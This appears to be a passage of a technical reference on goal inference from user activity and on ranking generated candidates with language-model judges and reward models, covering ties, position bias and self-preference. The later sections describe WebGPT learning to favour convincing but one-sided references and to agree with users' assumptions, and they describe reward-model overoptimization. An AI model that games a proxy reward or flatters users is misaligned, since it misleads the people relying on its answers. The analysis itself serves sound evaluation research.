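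Shaikh and colleagues also compared the confidence scores with the participants' judgements using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version without search scored 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 that answering 0.5 every time would give.

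Shaikh and colleagues describe the full system as well calibrated, but its score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the roughly 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24) that a system would get by giving every proposition the same confidence of 0.76. The confidences may still rank the propositions better than this suggests, because most of the error came from confidences that were too low, and rescaling could correct some of that. Every rated proposition with the maximum confidence was true. A ranker could reasonably rely on the propositions with the highest confidence, but it would be a mistake to rule out a goal just because its confidence is low.

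A system can compare possible goals with each other instead of scoring each statement alone. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this during a conversation. In its example, a user asks a shopping assistant for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then rules out dairy. After each exchange, the paper's system, GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), proposes new sets of goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest.

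An earlier thesis on the method, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), explains why standard Bayesian inference is difficult here. Nobody can list every goal that a sentence might express, so the system has to work with a short list of hypotheses. It also needs a likelihood for each one, meaning how probable the conversation would be if that goal were true.

In the version by Ma and colleagues, a language model looks at the conversation and decides which of two goal sets is more likely. The winner gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. The system compares a random 30% of the possible pairs. It then estimates each set's win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, whose average is

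(win points + 1) / (win points + loss points + 2)

The system treats a goal set as certain enough to act on if this average is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. Two outright wins and no losses give 5/6, or 0.83, which falls short. Three wins give 7/8, or 0.875, which passes. A set with one outright loss needs eight wins to pass.

Each goal set has its own win rate, so the win rates need not add up to 1, and two wordings of the same goal can both score highly. Ma and colleagues describe the method as computing a distribution over goal sets, but using the win rates as probabilities would require merging duplicates and rescaling.

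Pairwise comparison worked very well in one narrow test. Ma and colleagues took 30 multiple-choice questions and wrote four versions of each of the five answers, giving 20 candidates per question. Pairwise comparison ranked a correct answer first every time, while asking a model directly for the likeliest candidate, or for a set of probabilities, succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. Choosing a goal, like choosing an answer, is therefore limited by whether the pool of candidates contains a correct one.

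Ma and colleagues then tested the whole system on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. Language models played the users, each following a written profile (one was a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy), and other language models scored the results. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat assistants that had the conversation, or a summary of it, but no list of goals. This is weak evidence, because the researchers tried seven configurations of GOOD but only one model setting for the simpler assistants. The best of seven will often score higher by chance, even if tracking goals doesn't help. In a small check, human raters gave similar rankings to the language-model judge, but they were also scoring results against a profile rather than their own goals.

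### One goal or several

Suppose that the inference goes well and leaves three plausible goals, with probabilities of 0.43, 0.30 and 0.27. These are invented numbers, though they are close to the shares of Poppins participants who chose the first, second and third inferred goal. The pool contains two candidates:

| | Goal 1 (0.43) | Goal 2 (0.30) | Goal 3 (0.27) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
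| Candidate A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Candidate B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

A system that ranks by the most likely goal picks A, which serves the user badly 57% of the time. If it instead ranks by the average score across goals, weighted by each goal's probability, it picks B. The weighted average for A is 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.50.

But B may be the kind of generic output that a single objective was supposed to avoid. A comment on a paper draft that helps a little with the argument, the methods and the style may not help much with any of them. If the system averaged over twenty vague guesses, its output would probably be about as generic as an ordinary chatbot's.

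I think this objection is less serious when there are only a few goals and all of them come from the user's own work, since a candidate that serves all three can still be specific to that person. Averaging also favours A over the compromise once the first goal's probability passes about 69%, if the other two goals stay in the same proportion to each other. The system then gives specialised help when the evidence is strong and hedges when it is weak. People may also want several things at once. In the formal model that Ma and colleagues use, the reward is the number of the user's current goals that an outcome satisfies, so B isn't a hedge for a user who really has all three.

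The middle course is to ask the user which goal they have. With only A and B in the pool, a truthful answer raises the expected score from 0.67 to 0.76, because the system can show A to users with the first goal and B to everyone else. If the system asks before generating, it can write candidates for the goal the user names. If it can then score 0.9 on whichever of the three goals that is, the expected score is 0.90. Asking therefore helps more before generation than after, and it is worthwhile if the gain outweighs the interruption to the user.

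GOOD marks the goal sets that miss its thresholds as uncertain and passes them to the model that plans the next action, so that the assistant can ask about them. This makes conversations longer and requires more calls to the model.

A system can also decide to show nothing, which ordinary best-of-N never does. Gumbo, an assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their user model, generates five suggestions for each new proposition, such as searching for cheap suit rentals near the wedding. It shows a suggestion only if

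P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

A suggestion is worth making when P > C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂), where P is the probability that the user would find it useful, B is the benefit if they do, C₁ is the harm of interrupting them with a useless suggestion, and C₂ is the harm of withholding a useful one. If B is 5, C₁ is 4 and C₂ is 1, P must be above 0.40. If a deadline triples C₁, P must be above 0.67.

The rule is sound, but a language model supplies all four numbers, and errors in them directly affect the decision. Shaikh and colleagues found that Gumbo still sometimes made too many suggestions at once, so they limited it to one per minute. Five people used Gumbo for five days, though it only observed them on the first day. Two of the five asked to keep using it. All five knew the researchers or knew someone who did, so this is weak evidence of how strangers would react.

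*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, Coco, that adjusts when it offers help based on the user's reactions to earlier offers. Coco stores its long-term knowledge as general user model propositions. In a week-long study with ten people, its F1 score, which falls when it interrupts needlessly or misses a moment when help was welcome, rose from 0.20 to 0.52 out of 1. It still made many mistakes about when to step in after a week of adaptation.

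### Old evidence and corrections

A long record also contains things that are no longer true. The general user model therefore multiplies a proposition's relevance to a search by exp(−2 × α × age), where age is in days and α is the decay score. If α runs from 0.1 to 1, like the confidence scores, even the most durable proposition loses half its weight in about three and a half days. This rate suits "User is debugging a memory leak" much better than "User is a PhD student". Applications can switch the decay off, and a new observation can lead the model to revise an old proposition, but a fact that rarely appears on screen could fade from the results while it is still true.

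PARL has nearly the opposite problem because it assumes fixed preferences, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a reviewer changed style after the sixth of ten reviews. Criteria for the old style would fit six reviews and criteria for the new style would fit four, so at a threshold of 1.0 PARL would drop both. This is safer than guessing, but it loses the new style, which is the one that matters for the next review.

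Users can often settle such conflicts quickly. In Tempo, they can reword an inferred life goal, remove it, merge it with another, or move the activities that support it. For example, the lead researcher found that Tempo had filed some administrative messages under a goal of becoming more visible in the profession. After the researcher removed that activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two of the goals.

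The 14 participants edited goals in two interfaces. One showed each goal with the activities and actions that led to it, and the other showed only the screenshots. With the activities visible, 93% felt they could see well enough how the system had reached its conclusions, compared with 43% for screenshots alone. The two interfaces also displayed different sets of goals, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. Participants rated the experience of editing, but Sapkota and colleagues did not measure whether the edits improved the goals or later inferences. Measuring that would take several rounds over a longer period.

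Editing was harder when people could tell that a goal was wrong but couldn't say what should replace it. One participant suggested that the system "regenerate a couple options and I could choose from them", which would make the user the ranker of a pool of candidate goals. Others accepted goals they found flattering without checking the evidence. Edits can also become outdated, because Tempo does not revise goals that users have edited. A goal that someone corrected in March will still be there in September unless they remember to change it.

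### What a longer record exposes

The general user model includes an audit meant to keep out information the user wouldn't expect it to hold. The audit follows contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. A model identifies what kind of data an observation contains, whom the data concerns and who would receive it, then admits or blocks the observation. For example, if someone has never shared bank details, the audit should block a page that contains them.

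A model has to read the page to make this decision, so the audit protects the stored record but not the initial reading. Tempo adds an earlier step, in which a program on the user's computer deletes screenshots that contain patterns such as card numbers. Tempo then sends the remaining screenshots to Google's Gemini model in the cloud. Sapkota and colleagues did not measure what the filters removed.

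In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 propositions as violations of their privacy. At that rate, a collection of 300 propositions would contain about 12 violations. One participant was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Those friends had not agreed to appear in a user model, and the participant can't consent for them.

Another participant's model contained, with fairly high confidence, interests that came from a phishing email. This is both a privacy problem and a ranking problem, because anyone who can email a person can try to change the system's model of them. An advertiser could make its product look like something the user already wants, and the ranker would then favour suggestions that mention it.

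Coco reduces one of these risks by processing screenshots on the user's own machine, which Shao and colleagues show is possible with a single high-end graphics card. But a second agent, which carries out the tasks, receives the accumulated context and can search the memory. If that agent runs on a remote server, the conclusions drawn from the screenshots still leave the machine, and they may be more sensitive than the screenshots themselves. Sapkota and colleagues point out that a screenshot captures one moment, while a hierarchy of goals describes what someone is trying to do with their life, and they recommend protecting the hierarchy as carefully as a password.

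Observation can also distort the record. One Tempo participant worked harder than usual during the week, and another blocked WhatsApp. Some forgot about the recording after a few days, which probably made their behaviour more natural but also meant they stopped deciding what to hide.

The task determines how much of this exposure is necessary. PARL needs about eight to ten texts, which a person can select and check before handing them over. GOOD uses only what the user types during the conversation. Continuous recording makes more sense for an assistant like Gumbo, which has to detect a need before anyone mentions it. For ranking four comments on a paper draft, the draft and one question to the writer may be enough.

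## A language-model judge tested on 5,000 prompts

Once a system has an objective, a ranker must find the candidate that best serves it. Poppins uses a judge that scores relevance from 0 to 1, but the studies of Poppins did not settle how well that judge finds the best candidate. Landesberg tested a similar judge on pools of candidates that already had quality scores. The judge did respectably on the usual measure but captured only about a fifth of the gain that a perfect ranker would have achieved.

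The paper is a single-author preprint. Its 5,000 prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to language models and vote on the answers. The main test used four candidate answers per prompt. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored each candidate separately from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness.

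Landesberg compared these scores with the reference scores between 0 and 1 that came with the published data, which he used as released. The reference scores are a proxy for true quality, so the "best" candidate here is only the one with the highest reference score. A judge whose preferences happen to match those behind the reference scores will look better than it should.

GPT-5 picked the best candidate for 31.6% of prompts. Picking at random would succeed 25% of the time.

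### Agreement between prompts and within one

People usually check a judge by its correlation with reference scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Across all candidates pooled together, GPT-5's correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But this number combines the ability to notice that some prompts get better answers than others, whichever model replies, with the ability to tell better answers from worse ones for the same prompt.

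An invented example with two candidates per prompt shows how far the two can diverge:

| Prompt | Quality of A and B | Judge's scores for A and B | Judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple recipe | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.90 | B |
| A tax question | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.50 | B |
| An obscure legal point | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20 | B |

The overall correlation is 0.94 because the judge correctly scores answers about recipes higher than answers to legal questions. But generate-then-rank compares candidates for the same prompt, and among those the judge picks the worse one every time.

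To measure how well the judge compares candidates for the same prompt, as selection requires, Landesberg subtracts each prompt's average score from its candidates' scores, separately for the judge and the reference. The correlation between the two sets of adjusted scores, called the *within-prompt correlation*, was 0.27 for GPT-5.

The overall correlation was higher because most of the variation in scores is between prompts (81% in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's). Given these shares, agreement between prompts contributes about 0.41 of the 0.47, and agreement within prompts about 0.06. If GPT-5's preferences among candidates were replaced with random noise of the same size, its overall correlation would fall only to 0.41, but it would be useless for selection.

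The overall correlation can still be the right check for comparing how well two models answer on average, because errors on single prompts tend to cancel out over thousands of prompts. A user who sees only one answer is still affected by any error on that prompt.

Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg's data include a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. When this response was added to the test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and GPT-5 captured 67% of the possible gain instead of 21%. But the judge was no better at separating the four reasonable candidates, which is what it would have to do in a real system.

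### Recovery

That share of the possible gain is called *recovery*:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Q_judge is the average quality, over all the prompts, of the candidates the judge picks. Q_random is the same average for picking at random, and Q_best is the average for always picking the best candidate. A recovery of 0% means the judge does no better than chance, and 100% means it always picks the best candidate.

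The earlier pool had qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties all four candidates, its pick is random and averages about 0.74, so recovery is 0%. If it ties only the top two, its pick averages 0.80 and recovery is about 37%. If it always picks the second-best candidate, recovery is about −27%, because a random pick sometimes lands on the 0.90 and so averages more than that candidate's 0.70.

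In one idealised case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation exactly. Suppose that the qualities of the candidates for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the judge's score is

S = ρO + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

O is the candidate's quality, Z is random noise with the same distribution as O, and ρ is the within-prompt correlation. A candidate with score S then has an expected quality of ρS. The judge picks the highest S, so the expected quality of its pick is ρ times the expected highest score. Scores and qualities have the same distribution, so the highest score equals the highest quality on average. The judge therefore gains ρ times what a perfect ranker gains.

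With four candidates, a perfect ranker's pick is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the pick of a judge with a correlation of 0.27 is about 0.28 above it. Under these assumptions, a larger pool increases the judge's gain but not its share of the perfect ranker's gain, because the pool size cancels out of that ratio.

The formula predicts a recovery of 27% for GPT-5, but the measured recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties, which the formula assumes never happen, but also mentions that the scores may not be normally distributed and that the judge may be noisier on some candidates than others. No experiment in the paper separates these causes.

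Landesberg also scored 500 of the prompts with five other judges:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation overestimated recovery for every judge, and recovery stayed fairly close to the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg suggests that selecting from four candidates becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This is only a rough guide, because it also associates 25% recovery with a correlation of 0.17, and GPT-5 recovered less than 25% with a correlation of 0.27.

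The 21% figure applies to only one judge and one set of reference scores. GPT-5.2 recovered more than three times as much as GPT-5, and there are newer models than either. The paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.2 may be a better judge, and it rated far fewer pairs as ties than the others did. Its preferences may also be closer to those of whatever produced the reference scores.

Ordinary best-of-N uses one generator, which should make its candidates harder to separate than candidates from different models. Landesberg tested the single-generator case on 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%. Twenty-four prompts are far too few to establish the recovery figure, but the result is a good reason to repeat the test on a larger scale, since most systems use a single generator.

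### Ties and the scoring scale

GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. It gave tied scores to 66.5% of pairs of candidates for the same prompt, while the reference scores tied 16.1%. Part of the reason is that its scores vary little with quality. When the reference places a candidate 10 points out of 100 above the average for its prompt, GPT-5 places it only about 1.8 points above. A judge that favors round numbers will often give the same score to candidates that differ by so little.

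When GPT-5 ranked one candidate above the other, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. The system has to choose at random between tied candidates, so counting each tie as half right lowers agreement to 55.2%.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, studied how much of this depends on the way developers ask for a verdict. Their purpose was to select training data, which involves the same step of keeping the best of several responses. Three judges scored 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in several formats, and the team compared the results with scores from GPT-4. The ranges in this table cover the three judges:

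| Format | Prompts where the top score is tied | Judge picks a response GPT-4 rated best |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Tournament of pairs | 4–10% | 38–54% |

A random pick would succeed 36% of the time, because GPT-4 sometimes rated several responses equally best. When the judge gives only a yes/no verdict, more than three-quarters of the selections are decided by chance.

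The 0–100 scale does better, but by much less than its 101 values suggest. All three judges put most of their scores on multiples of five, and 70% of one judge's scores were 85, 75, 45 or 65. Gondara and colleagues calculate how many equally used levels would produce the same spread. One of their two measures is 1 divided by the chance that two random responses get the same score, so a 14.3% chance of a tie corresponds to 7 levels. By these measures, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 levels and the 1–5 scale to 3 to 4.

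On the 0–100 scale, these judges had responses tied for the highest score in fewer than half of prompts, while Landesberg reports such ties in 99%. Much of the difference is probably because Gondara and colleagues used responses from a variety of models, while Landesberg used three from one Llama model, two of them with identical instructions.

Breaking ties helps only if the judge can distinguish between the tied candidates. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each candidate, which cut ties at the top from 99% to 29% but raised the judge's accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. A finer scoring scale doesn't help much either. In a simulation, a scale with 20 levels recovered 54.9% and a continuous one 57.6%.

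Gondara and colleagues tested only judges that replied with their single most likely verdict. A system that can read the model's probability for each verdict could use them to compute an average, which would give nearly continuous scores even on a 1–5 scale. The team also trained 66 small models, most of them on data selected in these ways. Models trained on selected data usually did better than those trained on randomly chosen data, but no format was reliably better than another. The differences in the table may therefore matter less for training, which combines thousands of selections, than for someone who sees a single result.

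### Comparing candidates in pairs

One remedy for frequent ties between separate scores is to show the judge two candidates and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs, telling it to declare a tie only if the two were indistinguishable.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
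| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When separate scores tied but the reference preferred one candidate, the direct comparison picked that candidate 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect. The pairs include 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflate both recovery figures, but both methods judged the same pairs.

The tournament in Gondara and colleagues' study seems to contradict this. It compared every pair of responses to a prompt once and scored each response by its average chance of winning. It left very few ties but picked a top-rated response less often than the 0–100 scale did.

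At least part of the problem was *position bias*, a preference for whichever response comes first or second. To measure it, Gondara and colleagues showed judges the same pairs in both orders. They scored each verdict from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the judge's real preference for a response and b is its preference for the first position, then

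verdict when the response comes first = q + b

verdict when the response comes second = −q + b

q is half the difference between the two verdicts, and b is half their sum. For DeepSeek and Qwen, b was −0.33, a mild preference for the second position. For Nvidia's Nemotron, b was +0.89, a larger preference for the first. When the team showed Nemotron two copies of the same response, it rated them equal only 42% of the time.

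Swapping the order would have cancelled much of this, but the tournament showed each pair once and always put the response listed earlier in first position. Suppose that four responses are equally good and the judge has Nemotron's average bias. The tournament's formula turns a verdict of +0.89 into a 71% chance of winning, which leads to these averages:

| Response | Matches in first position | Average chance of winning |
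|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 3 of 3 | 71% |
| Listed second | 2 of 3 | 57% |
| Listed third | 1 of 3 | 43% |
| Listed fourth | 0 of 3 | 29% |

A language-model judge can select the first response even when only its position distinguishes it from the others. Nemotron selected the first of four listed responses for 67.5% of prompts, and DeepSeek selected the last for 44.6%. Without position bias, each figure would be close to 25%.

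The schedule explains why the bias distorted the tournament so much. A position preference affects only one verdict when there are two candidates, and matters mainly when they are close, but with four candidates and a fixed schedule it repeatedly favours the same one. The judges also differed, and GPT-5 is probably a stronger judge than the three smaller models. Gondara and colleagues note that other researchers found position biases ranging from 0.04 or less in leading models to more than 0.10 in judges already in use, so developers have to measure the bias in their own judges.

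Even so, Landesberg's results with four candidates are weaker than the best-of-two result. In one analysis, pairwise judging recovered 51.3% and separate scores recovered 20.7%, but the analysis used whatever comparisons were available, and only about one prompt in 5,000 had all six. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons, separate scores did better. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as much text as the scores did.

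The samples are small, and the paper doesn't explain why GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% here and 21.0% in the main test. It also doesn't report showing the judge each pair in both orders, so position bias may have affected the results. Most plausibly, direct comparison helps when the judge has a preference that its separate scores don't show. If the scores already work well, or the judge can't tell the candidates apart, extra verdicts mostly add noise and computation.

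The number of calls also grows quickly with the number of candidates. Comparing every pair once takes 6 calls for four candidates, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred, and using both orders doubles that. A system could make fewer calls by scoring every candidate and then comparing only those tied for the top score, in both orders. Neither paper tested this combination.

### From one pair to a whole pool

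Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on a harder kind of candidate, the work of research agents that search for sources and write a report. They took an agent's record or report and planted one error in it, such as an invented finding or a citation to the wrong source. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the altered copy. The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of errors in reasoning, 54.5% of errors in using tools and 47.5% of errors in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so a success rate below 50% doesn't mean a judge did worse than guessing.

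The researchers then put each original in a set with four to seven flawed versions. Accuracy fell, most sharply for the long records of an agent's steps and less for the finished reports. This task is closer to best-of-N, so the drop means that a judge's accuracy on pairs is not enough to predict how well it will choose from a pool.

However, some of the fall comes simply from comparing the original with more copies. A judge that scored at random, without ties, would prefer the original to one flawed copy half the time but would rank it above all five only one time in six. Recovery doesn't have this problem, because it compares the judge with a random pick from the same pool. It also takes into account how bad a wrong pick is. In this test, a near-perfect report with one wrong citation number counts as a complete failure, though many users would prefer it to a poor report whose citation numbers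 are all correct.

Judges did better on small pieces of text. When GPT-5.4 scored only the altered step of an agent's reasoning, with the earlier steps as context, its accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. In a real system, nobody knows in advance which step contains the error, so the judge would have to check all of them. Checking each step separately multiplies the computation and can miss faults that only show up in the whole, such as a report that drifts from the question.

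### Favouring familiar or longer text

A judge may also favour its own text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the average rank from the other seven, and all eight showed the effect. Showing the models' names reduced this gap by about 0.09 positions.

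Comparing ranks for the same answer rules out the possibility that a model ranks its answers highly just because they are good, but it doesn't show that the model recognises its own writing and ranks it higher for that reason. A model that favours one treatment will recommend it when writing answers and give high ranks to answers that recommend it. We have no doctors' ratings as a reference, so we can't tell how often the other seven were right.

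*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution, because its results suggest that earlier estimates of self-preference were much too high. Models often vote for their own wrong answers on questions they find hard, but they might vote for another model's wrong answers to those questions too. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from another model and counted only the difference in the judge's votes as self-preference. In their reruns of four earlier studies, this removed an average of about 90% of the measured effect. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of general requests, the figure fell from 39.1% to 6.8%. This doesn't overturn Ansari and colleagues' finding, since some self-preference remained and the models were older than those in the medical study.

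Labels alone can bias a judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of constraints for a story, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. They gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

For ordinary best-of-N, self-preference matters less than these results suggest. If every candidate comes from the same model, a bonus for that model's text raises all the scores together without changing their order. Self-preference matters when a pool mixes models or includes the user's own writing. A related bias could still affect a pool from one model. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges rated more predictable text higher than people did. Such a judge would tend to pick the most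 typical draft, which is a problem for a system meant to avoid generic output.

Length can affect any pool, because drafts from the same model differ in length. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), judges compared each response with a padded version of it. On a scale where 0 is neutral, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, both strong preferences for the longer text. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. When the longer response was more complete, all five judges usually chose it.

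In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found hardly any length bias in 21 judges, with none above 0.011 on a standard set of questions. They used a different measure and warn against generalising from it. Landesberg also found no systematic effect of length on GPT-5's errors. The bias therefore seems to depend on the judge and the material. Padding a few good answers with filler is an easy way to check for it.

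### What to measure before relying on a judge

The most useful test starts with pools of candidates from the generator that the system will use. People should rate every candidate, including those the judge rejects. If the objective belongs to one user, that user should do the rating, because a reference score for general quality doesn't measure whether a comment answers a particular reviewer. Developers can then calculate recovery and the within-prompt correlation from these ratings.

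Estimating recovery takes a fairly large sample. With 5,000 prompts, Landesberg's estimate had a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 100 similar prompts would leave a margin of about 16 points, too wide to distinguish a weak judge from a fairly useful one.

Developers should also count how often the top score is tied, and choose a statistic that treats a tie as a random choice among the tied candidates. Gondara and colleagues found that the yes/no format scored best for two of their three judges on Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of agreement between rankings, because tau-b discounts ties. Recalibrating the scores is no substitute for better judgement. Across five judges, Landesberg found that stretching or compressing the scale raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery practically unchanged,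 because the candidates stayed in the same order.

If the judge compares candidates, developers should show it each pair in both orders and give it two copies of the same text. They can compare its picks with those of simple alternatives, such as choosing at random, taking the longest draft, or using a judge that doesn't know the user's objective. Poppins has not yet been tested against the last of these.

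They should report both recovery and the gain itself, because a large share of a small gain may not justify the extra computation. In the example pool, where the best candidate has a quality of 0.90, a recovery of 21% raises the expected quality from about 0.74 to 0.78. If all four candidates were within 0.02 of each other, even a perfect judge would add less than 0.02.

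## Reward models: from WebGPT to the overoptimization experiments

A general language model can judge candidates with only a prompt, but the older approach is to train a reward model on people's choices between answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example from OpenAI, where the team taught GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to search the web with text commands, collect quotations and write a paragraph-long answer with references. They first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same text browser. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of its answers, and the team trained a reward model on around 16,000 of these comparisons.

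The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the difference between two numbers predicts which answer a person will choose:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. For each question, the largest version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers, each after its own browsing session, and the system returned the one with the highest score.

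| Best-of-64 against | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|
| Answers by people using the same browser | 56% |
| The highest-voted answers on Reddit | 69% |
| A single answer from the same model | 68% |

The Reddit result is the less informative of the first two. The questions came from a forum where people ask for simple, original explanations, and many had received only a few low-effort answers. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56% result, because the model and the people it was compared with had the same tools and similar instructions. They attribute the model's advantage to the human comparisons, because a model that only imitates people would not normally beat them more than half the time.

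The best of 64 answers, chosen by a perfect ranker, would beat a single answer 64 times in 65 (about 98%). The reward model's choice won 68% of the time, a little over a third of the possible gain above 50%. As with the Poppins judge, some of the gap exists because people find some answers equally good.

### Ranking compared with training

Nakano and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored higher, then took a single answer. This version beat the imitation-only model 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64. The team did not directly compare the reinforcement-learning version with best-of-64.

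WebGPT suggests several reasons why ranking worked better than reinforcement learning. Sixty-four browsing sessions visit many more websites than one, and the reward model scores the answers after seeing what each session found. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers by imitation-only and best-of-N systems, so its scores may have been less reliable for the unusual answers that reinforcement learning produces. Reinforcement learning also has many settings to tune. Combining the two methods added little to ranking alone, partly because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves fewer distinct answers to rank.

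Ranking does better in the comparison partly because it uses far more computing per question. Reinforcement learning needs extra computing only once, during training, while best-of-64 runs 64 browsing sessions for every question. Nakano and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computing per question, a moderate amount of ranking was most efficient, with 4 answers for their smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

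The reward model could also learn the raters' blind spots. Raters checked whether the references supported an answer, because researching each claim independently would have taken too long. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for picking references that look convincing, even if they give a one-sided view of the evidence. WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in a question, an early sign of the preference for agreement that later appeared in chatbots. When raters miss a fault, their choices don't train the ranker to avoid it, and a larger pool contains more answers with that fault.

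### A reward model in place of people

To find out when a larger pool starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of the winners from pools of many sizes. Human ratings on that scale are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model, called the "gold" model, in place of human raters and treated its score as the true quality.

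The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It compared 100,000 pairs of responses and always marked the one it scored higher as better. The team trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then ran best-of-N with each proxy as the ranker and looked up the winners' gold scores.

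The winners' gold scores rose and then fell, while their proxy scores kept rising. This is overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues connect to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

To compare pools of different sizes, they needed a measure of how strongly best-of-N changes what the generator produces. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-N, it has a simple form that follows from the formula near the start of this reference. Ranking makes a text N × Q^(N−1) times as likely as before, where Q is the share of the generator's output that scores no higher. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the texts that best-of-N returns:

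average of log N + (N − 1) × log Q

The winner of N drafts has an average log Q of −1/N, so

divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here log is the natural logarithm. If the winner were always the highest-scoring text the generator could write, the divergence would be log N. The second term corrects for the fact that winners usually score slightly lower than that. The divergence is 0 for one candidate, 0.64 for four, 3.17 for 64 and 8.21 for 10,000. It grows slowly because doubling an already large pool adds only about 0.69. The formula assumes that no candidates tie. If the generator always wrote the same text, for example, the divergence would be 0 at any N.

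### The curve

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score of the winners closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence. R is 0 for the generator's average response, and one unit of R is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. The highest point is at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

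With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Candidates (N) | d | True quality, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
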